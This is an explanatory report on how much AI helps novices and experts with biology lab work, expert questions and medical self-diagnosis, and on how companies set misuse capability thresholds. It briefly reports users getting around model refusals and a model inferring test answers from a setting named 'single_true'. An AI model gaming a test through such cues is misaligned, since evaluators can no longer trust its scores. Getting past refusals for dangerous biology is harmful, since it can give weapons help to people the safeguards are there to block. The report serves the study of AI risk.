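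Luck could greatly affect the main outcome. In the AI group, 14 people produced a virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four completed all the core tasks. In the internet group, the numbers were nine, 14 and five. The result therefore depended partly on whether the same few people happened to succeed at both hard tasks. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, one or two lucky participants can substantially change a success rate of about 6%.

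### Six days sooner

AI users finished growing cells about six days sooner on average (33.3 days against 39.3), with a confidence interval from one day to eleven. This sounds like speedup, but the average counts everyone who hadn't finished by the end of the trial as having taken 53 days. Leaving aside the people who dropped out,

average days = 53 − s × (53 − d)

where s is the share of people who finished during the trial and d is the average day on which they did so. The average falls if finishers get faster, but also if there are more of them.

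Putting the published figures into this formula gives a d of about 28 days for the internet group and 24 for AI users. If AI had raised s without changing d, the average would have fallen by more than three days. So slightly more than half of the six-day difference comes from extra finishers, and the rest from quicker ones. The extra finishers may also be a result of speedup, if they would have succeeded without AI in the ninth or tenth week.

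Half of the AI group had finished by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45. That 14-day gap is uncertain because only 55% of the internet group finished. The group's completion curve was probably rising slowly near the 50% mark, so a few more or fewer successes could move the median by weeks. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so these figures don't measure the hours spent growing cells.

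### Progress through the steps

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each participant got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of AI users than of other participants reached every step except the last one in assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22.)

The steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, and the same people attempted all of the tasks, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. At least 21 wins out of 22 is therefore more likely to happen by chance than it would be if each step were an independent coin toss, when the odds would be about 1 in 180,000. Hong and colleagues' statistical model is more informative because it takes each person's furthest step in a task as a single result. It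 estimates a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

Early progress may also be of little use later. AI users asked for their first DNA materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to ask for the right ones. Later in the same task, 22 AI users and 18 people in the internet group produced at least one acceptable piece of DNA. Of these, 12 AI users (55%) and 14 people in the internet group (78%) went on to produce both pieces without errors. The difference could be due to chance, or AI may have helped weaker participants reach a stage where it couldn't help them finish.

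The measured difference between the groups also depends on the checkpoint. Ten people in each group passed the intermediate test for producing a virus, but 14 AI users and nine participants without AI passed the final test. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, Hong and colleagues lowered the passing threshold for the final test to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. As a result, more AI users passed the final test than the intermediate one, so people could pass it without passing the earlier step.

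Counting steps can't show that the people who got further would eventually have succeeded. The trial provides reasonable evidence that AI helped novices get started and advance, but no evidence that it let more of them complete the core tasks.

### Why so few successes leave so much uncertainty

The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on how many people succeed, not on how many take part. An approximate 95% confidence interval comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by

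e^(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m))

where a and b are the numbers who succeeded in the two groups, and n and m are the sizes of the groups. For growing cells, with 53 and 42 successes, this factor is about 1.3. For the full set of core tasks, with four and five, it is about 3.6. The same participants therefore give a fairly precise answer to one question and a very vague answer to the other.

The trial does limit how many extra people AI could have helped. The difference in completion of the core tasks was −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9. A rise from 4% to 10%, which would mean 60 more successes for every thousand people who tried, would fit both this interval and the one for the risk ratio. AI could have more than doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it, but an increase of 15 or 20 points is unlikely.

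Active Site had planned for much higher completion rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the actual rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. A standard calculation suggests that a 90% chance of detecting that rise would have required more than 400 people in each group.

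Outside forecasters also expected more successes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while people with a strong forecasting record predicted 8% and 16%.

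After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which lets results on one task inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (Its upper limit matches that of the raw risk ratio for the core tasks by coincidence.)

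The pooled figure is the best single summary of the trial, but it concerns individual tasks and is still consistent with no benefit. The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all the core tasks, even though fewer people did so with AI than without it, because the estimate also draws on AI users' better results elsewhere. This is reasonable if AI helps to a similar extent with different laboratory tasks, but misleading if it helps people grow cells and does nothing for the hardest part of the sequence.

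### Bad advice, poor questions and unskilled hands

The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. At first, these errors didn't seem to be the main obstacle. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 people succeeded, which suggested that most of the others had failed during the lab work.

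Researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the participants' chats and notebooks and reached a different conclusion. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many participants had requested the right pieces of DNA along with wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

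If all 60 had begun with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, since people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. But 25 would have been 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who finished, so correct advice might have changed the result for this task considerably.

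Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They also found that the 2025 models were much less reliable when people asked poorly worded questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit. Before this reanalysis, Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who had seen the trial's results. The forecasters expected only 7% of AI users to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

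Novices may also not have used the models well. They lacked the background to spot a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. Some barely used AI, and 40% of the group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. People who used AI more weren't detectably more likely to succeed at growing cells. Heavier use could still have helped, because people who are stuck have more reason to ask questions, and this could hide a benefit.

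The AI users' opinion of the models fell over the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations work better than text for teaching techniques such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Such skills, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, are called tacit knowledge.

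Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Still, the trial gives some reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is as large a barrier as many people assumed. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, though this task was expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Far more people failed to assemble DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in planning on a computer. Hands-on skill mattered there too, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan didn't succeed, though some may have run out of time.

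### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial that Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had already run. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a particular protein, which takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

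On the first attempt, three of the five AI users completed all three days, compared with one of the five others. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. With so few people, either gap could easily be chance. The gap also narrowed once people had another try, as it would if AI mainly made them faster. (A chemical test later found the protein in samples from only three of the AI users and two of the others.)

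Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the two groups more alike, so the pilot can't show how many would have succeeded alone. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, argues that the pilot matters mainly for its close observation of what went wrong. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

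The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any benefit is easy to see. Active Site's trial shows the risk in that advice, since hardly anyone completed the core tasks with AI either. The ideal task is nearly impossible without AI but feasible for many people with it, and researchers can't be sure a task meets both conditions until they run the trial.

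### Lessons for the next trial

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, draws several lessons from it in an essay for METR. The first is that trials are slow compared with AI releases. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas a team of four worked on this trial for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes holding such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests that companies run on every model can be trusted. His proposal works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model.

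The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing some of the written tests. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can organize a study of this size. He also says that most costs are fixed, so testing another model with participants already recruited would be straightforward. But spreading the same number of people over more models would leave even fewer successes for each comparison.

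Trials with experts would be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and research that could help someone make a weapon needs closer oversight. Testing for capability extension would also require problems that experts can't yet solve, and success is much harder to define when nobody knows the answer. But such trials may be more relevant to the worst risks, because experts need less help to reach a dangerous level of ability. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more and comes first.

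Righetti says it is unclear whether trials like this one understate or overstate what AI can do for people in the real world. Someone with more than eight weeks might learn to use the models better, and others might build tools that make the models easier to use. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and let participants do the stages as separate exercises. Someone working outside the trial would have to obtain everything and make each stage work with the next.

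He advises AI companies to develop safeguards without waiting for a trial to find a large effect. Filters for dangerous biological questions probably took months to build, and using them early gives companies time to fix the ones that block legitimate science.

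## Novices answering expert questions: people with AI compared with AI alone

AI models can't grow cells by themselves, so the laboratory trial could only compare people who had AI with people who didn't. With written questions, researchers can also score AI working alone. If people with AI score higher than people without it, AI has helped them. But if AI alone scores higher than both groups, people would have done better to give the question to the AI and copy its answer.

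*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of short questions, alternating between questions with AI and questions without it. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, worked on two sets of longer coding and design tasks. Most did a single task, and access to AI was assigned at random.

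Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most of the short questions to 13 hours for the longest task. AI users could consult several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control group could use the internet but not AI.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline result is that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. If the 5% is right, the interval corresponds to accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%.

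| Question set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | |
| Laboratory work with pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular biology methods | | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | | 42.2% | | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | | 27.8% | | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

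(The table leaves out scores that Zhang and colleagues show only in charts or didn't collect.)

On the first three sets, an answer counted as correct only if it picked out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Blind guessing would be right about 6% of the time at best, so novices with the internet did barely better than guessing on virology, if at all. Their scores also stayed largely flat during a session, while AI users' scores rose on most sets. The flat scores suggest that extra hours wouldn't have helped much, so this looks more like capability extension than speedup. The extension was limited, though, because AI users still got most questions wrong.

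Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time. Like BCG's data scientists, the experts worked without AI.

AI didn't help on the longest task, a virology design problem. The internet group scored 58.2% and AI users 53.4%, a difference that could be chance. Everyone received the most relevant paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues think this made the task a matter of reading rather than searching. If so, some of AI's advantage on the other question sets may come from finding the right source, and the control group might have done much better there with help finding sources.

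The models' safeguards don't seem to have got in the way. According to Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. Not mentioning a difficulty is weaker evidence than reporting none, and some participants had experience in testing language models. (The published percentages only fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of participants, so they probably count some people more than once.)

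### When the person lowers the score

On most question sets where Zhang and colleagues had the data, the best model working alone got the highest score. On molecular biology methods, it got about twice as many questions right as novices using AI.

Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception, but the evidence is weak. That part of the study had only 18 questions, so a score of 27.8% is about five correct answers. Some participants found the questions posted online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped that part early. Participants also had internet access and up to four hours per question, while each model working alone answered a single prompt.

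*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" to mean that a person with AI does better than the same person alone, and "synergy" to mean that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation is common, but synergy is rarer. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of 420 papers, finds that people with AI score about 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, the pair scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone. This is a demanding comparison because a user often doesn't know beforehand which of them will do better.

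Whether combining a person with AI improves performance depends heavily on which does better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an earlier review of 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI, those working with it outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than current ones.

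A person improves on AI alone only if they repair more drafts than they spoil. In terms of the earlier formula for AI drafts (a is the share that are right, b the share of those spoiled, r the share of wrong ones repaired), that means

(1 − a)r > ab, or r ÷ b > a ÷ (1 − a)

If the AI is right half the time, a person improves on its results by correcting a larger share of its wrong answers than the share of right ones they spoil. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the share corrected must be more than nine times the share spoiled, and at 99% it must be more than 99 times. Someone who occasionally overrules a right answer can therefore improve one model's results but worsen those of a more accurate successor, even if they correct and spoil answers at the same rates as before.

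Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to AI tended to score higher. This is a correlation, and they may have deferred more on questions the models handled well. Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. Even when AI users said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time.

A person can still add something if they know what the AI doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's advice as independent of their own knowledge when the two partly rest on the same information, so they count the shared part twice. With the AI's help, such people can do better than both the AI alone and themselves alone only if the AI is strong enough to help but not strong enough to replace them. This range of AI strength narrows as the overlap grows, and with enough overlap it disappears. What a novice has just read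 about a topic online probably overlaps a great deal with what a model learned from much of the same text.

How people use AI matters too. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), nine forecasters who worked closely with AI had an average error of 3.8, lower than any of the four models tested alone (4.6 to 7.1). Another nine, who used AI to check a guess they had already made, had an average error of 31.7, higher than the 14.7 for people without AI. The close collaborators differed sharply from the others in skill and background, so other people might not get the same results by copying their method.

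### Members of the public asking about symptoms

The gap between AI alone and people using it can be much larger than in biology. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants imagined themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They named conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, with each group using a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

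| | AI alone | People using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right response | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

Using a chatbot made no detectable difference to whether people chose the right response. The control group did better at naming a condition, with 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of success, which implies a control-group success rate of a little under half.

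In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models, compared with 95% when the models received the whole scenario. In roughly half of the conversations where one came up, people didn't include it in their final answers.

The first loss came largely from how people described the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the same dangerous headache in very similar terms, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

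The second loss came from choosing among suggestions. Chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than the chatbots' unfiltered suggestions. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, because a list needed only one relevant condition to succeed and users listed an average of only 1.3 conditions.

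Patients also couldn't get the 94.9% result by leaving the AI to work alone, because someone had already picked out the relevant facts and written them down for the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's experience and such a written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In an older study the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors reached from a referral letter and an interview matched the final one for 66 of 80 patients. A patient has to tell the AI things only they know, such as where it hurts, whereas a novice with a biology exam question has little to add.

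Chatbots could ask users more questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, tested one designed to draw out missing details. Participants rated it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot, but those ratings don't measure whether people reached the right conclusion.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers argues that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems, but doesn't name the studies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a newer product, but it uses written cases and no human users, so it doesn't test the preformulation gap. Using a second model to play the patient doesn't solve this problem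 either. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

People with medical training may get more out of AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with AI and 32.4% without it. On one case, 85.3% were correct with AI and none without it, which is a clear example of capability extension, though it is only one case. The students probably knew which details to give the model, but training may not explain the contrast with Bean and colleagues' participants, who faced different cases and used a different model.

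Qualified doctors don't always benefit from using AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial from the same year in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI still didn't reliably beat AI alone.

### Extension or delegation

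Capability extension, as defined at the start, depends only on whether the task gets done, so a novice who copies a correct answer from AI has extended their capability as much as one who works through the problem with AI. In everyday language, the novice who copies has delegated the task, like a shop owner who hires a programmer.

The difference often doesn't matter. The shop owner wants working software and may not care who understands the code. It also matters little when judging whether AI gives people access to dangerous information, since people can pass on an answer or act on it without understanding it. In that case, the score for AI alone is a useful warning, because Zhang and colleagues' novices got less out of the models than the models could provide, and people can learn to delegate better. Companies that set misuse thresholds by what novices achieve today could underestimate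 what people might later do with the same models.

Delegation becomes a problem when someone has to catch the AI's errors. A person who only passes on an answer can't tell whether it is right, though Zhang and colleagues' confidence figures suggest that novices often believe they can. Delegation is also a problem if the AI may not be available later. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) borrows a distinction between AI as a "coach" and AI as "steroids" or "sneakers". Delegation is closer to sneakers, because a runner keeps what a coach has taught but loses the benefit of the shoes after taking them off.

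One way to tell how much a person contributes is to give novices and experts the same AI and compare their scores. If both groups score the same as AI alone, neither is adding anything. If experts with AI do much better than novices with AI, the user's own knowledge still matters. Zhang and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they had no group of experts with AI.

### From written answers to laboratory work

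An older study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), did give AI to both experts and students. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university biology course, and they completed five written research tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and OpenAI recorded the time taken separately.

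With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither group saved time. The accuracy gains weren't statistically significant after a correction for the many comparisons, though OpenAI notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also gave the experts a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students with the ordinary version spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' bigger gain therefore doesn't show that expertise helps people use AI.

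GPT-4 is now far out of date, but the study also found that internet access, the comparator, gave participants more dangerous information than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI concluded that a lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise was more likely to hold people back than a lack of information. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit research organization, similarly points to missing hands-on knowledge, equipment and materials.

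The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this view, since models from the same year as Zhang and colleagues' didn't detectably help novices complete its core tasks. Suppose that success in the laboratory requires a correct plan and then the skill to carry it out:

chance of success = chance of a correct plan × chance of carrying it out

Suppose a novice with a correct plan carries it out successfully one time in five. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 5% to 50%, success rises from 1% to 10%. That is still a tenfold improvement, but a gain of 45 percentage points in correct plans becomes a gain of nine points in the laboratory. If novices can already find a correct plan online 60% of the time and AI raises that to 90%, success rises only from 12% to 18%, and a trial would need many hundreds of people to detect the difference.

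The second case may often be closer to reality. Written tests tend to use questions whose answers are hard to look up, which is why Zhang and colleagues' control group scored so low, but instructions for much routine laboratory work are easy to find with a search. A written question also states the problem for the novice, whereas someone whose experiment has failed has to notice what went wrong and describe it. This is the same preformulation gap that arises with patients.

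Written tests could also understate what AI adds. Most allow only one final answer, while a person in a laboratory can see a result, ask the AI about it and try again. Even if a novice adds little to a written answer, laboratory work still needs a person to carry it out, so AI alone is rarely an option there. OpenAI notes that this could change if "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, become more common.

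## Misuse thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies use test results like these to decide when a model needs stronger protection against misuse. Several publish safety frameworks, policies that name dangerous abilities in advance and describe what the company will do if a model reaches them. The level of ability that triggers these measures is called a capability threshold. To write one, a company has to decide whose abilities it worries about, what those people could have used instead of the model, and whether new abilities or faster work should count.

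The table shows the thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber misuse in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it was still rating models on the same scale in November. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

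| Threshold | Whose ability | Compared with | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Being able to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the AI alone | Not specified | An expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or the AI carrying out the whole process |
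| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Existing bottlenecks | Automating attacks so that they scale |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The AI alone | Not specified | Breaking into many well-protected systems, or running new kinds of attack from a stated goal |
| Anthropic, known types of weapon | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not specified | Significant help in making and using a catastrophic weapon |
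| Anthropic, new types of weapon | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Doing without one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |

Google DeepMind's thresholds are closer to a measure of harm. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company uses reference scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to judge whether a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Its standard for high-impact cyberattacks is similar but doesn't specify a type of attacker. Expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. More attackers, a higher chance of success and more destructive weapons would all raise it, as would speed if it made an attack more likely to succeed.

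The "novices" in OpenAI's policy have a relevant technical background, and those in Anthropic's may have a science degree. The participants in the laboratory trial therefore fit the description better than the English and film graduates who answered biology questions for Zhang and colleagues. None of the thresholds in the table is specifically about governments. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company added one in March 2025 for help to moderately resourced state weapons programs. The current policy instead has a threshold for help to a well-funded team, and Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it had in mind.

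### Why the comparison year matters

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed year as the baseline for at least one comparison. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor could miss a large cumulative increase. If each of five successive models made a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, no single step would look alarming, but together they would multiply the novice's chance of success by 3.7.

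Researchers can't run the trial OpenAI's wording implies, because they can't give a control group the internet of 2021. Even if they block AI answers, participants can still use newer websites, videos and papers. The fixed year is therefore more useful for explaining what the threshold means than for designing an experiment.

Companies can also compare their model with rivals' models, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis. If several similar models are already on sale, almost any new one adds little risk by this standard, however dangerous the models are as a group. Anthropic says it will still acknowledge high absolute risk then, and it requires approval from its board and its oversight trust if the comparison is a major part of a decision to go ahead.

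OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if the harm is new, meaning that it would be impossible with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that a large team could already carry out for a large sum would therefore count as new if AI let a small team do it cheaply. This test is broader than capability extension, which depends on whether a given person could ever have finished the task without AI.

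### Wider access and worse weapons

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, explains why companies have separate thresholds for known and new weapons. He argued that language models such as GPT-4, which can explain things to people with little training, would mainly let more people cause harms that experts could already cause. Biological design tools, which learn from data such as protein sequences, took expertise to use, so they would mainly increase the worst harm that skilled people could cause.

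OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and Anthropic's two thresholds closely follow this division. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also applies it to cyberattacks, where AI may significantly lower the barriers to entry or increase an attack's potential impact.

Both of Sandbrink's effects are forms of capability extension, since AI lets novices do what only experts could do before or lets experts do what nobody could. Speedup does not obviously fit either one, because an expert who makes a known weapon in half the time is not a new attacker and does not cause a new kind of harm.

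The division between general-purpose models and biological design tools has also weakened since 2023. In one test, a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, could run several families of these tools itself. If a chatbot can operate the tools, its user may not need a specialist's skill. Sandbrink warned that this combination could make worse weapons possible and put them within reach of more people.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

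Companies usually report their decisions in a system card, a document published with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rates the model High for biological and chemical risks. The High threshold concerns novices making real weapons, but the four tests behind the rating had the model answer written questions on its own. OpenAI reasoned that novices mainly lack laboratory skill and tacit knowledge, so it tested whether the model could supply these as well as experts could.

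| Test | Expert benchmark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

(Three of the benchmarks are roughly the score that the best fifth of experts reached. The 80% comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.)

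The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra got 38 of 60 questions right and fully or partly refused 16. It needed correct answers to ten of those 16 to reach the benchmark. OpenAI cautiously assumes that it could have answered all 16 correctly, so this result depends on questions the model did not fully answer.

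With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four tests. OpenAI says two of the three may no longer be informative because recent models score so high on them. OpenAI treats the High rating as a precaution and says further laboratory trials with people could change it. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's biological threshold. Neither decision is evidence that a novice has made, or could make, a weapon with these models.

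Precaution seems reasonable here because, as the laboratory trial showed, even a study with 153 participants can fail to detect a doubling of the success rate. A company that waited for proof could still be waiting long after release. But as models reach the maximum score on written tests, most strong models will get the same rating, and the rating will be less useful for judging how much any of them helps.

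OpenAI used four prediction tests for the Critical biological threshold. Three were new and based on unpublished experiments. Astra had to predict, for example, how changes to a harmless human protein would affect its function.

| Prediction test | Level that would cause concern | Best Astra score |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus used to deliver genes | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Function of altered human proteins | 0.60 | 0.40 |
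| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra reached none of the four levels, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical. OpenAI describes the levels as preliminary and difficult to set, and chose most of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The levels also apply to the model's predictions by itself, while the threshold concerns what an expert can do with the model's help. A model that predicts poorly might still help an expert who can tell its good ideas from its bad ones.

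Tests of AI alone can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to biology. In an older test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that only one would, because the name of a setting on the test computer included "single_true".

Anthropic has tested experts directly, though only on written work. In trials with Claude Mythos Preview that it reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of their plans was fully workable. Like the BCG consultants' code, this is at best partial evidence of capability extension.

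EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, kept the High biological rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again separates the tests for High from those for Critical. Outside testing described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities".

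*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) also describes the new card's exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model can carry out by itself. This is closer to the other half of the Critical threshold, where the AI needs no human at all. If that becomes realistic, novices' poor manual skills will offer much less protection than they did in 2025.

### The first Critical rating

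OpenAI has rated models Critical only for cybersecurity. Its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, it concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

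The cybersecurity tests fit the threshold much better than the biological ones, because the threshold concerns what AI can do without human guidance. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. Its security experts supervised but could not suggest ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

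Results from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, are less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new strategies against hardened targets. Whether Astra meets it depends on which systems count as hardened and how many count as "many", and OpenAI took the more cautious view.

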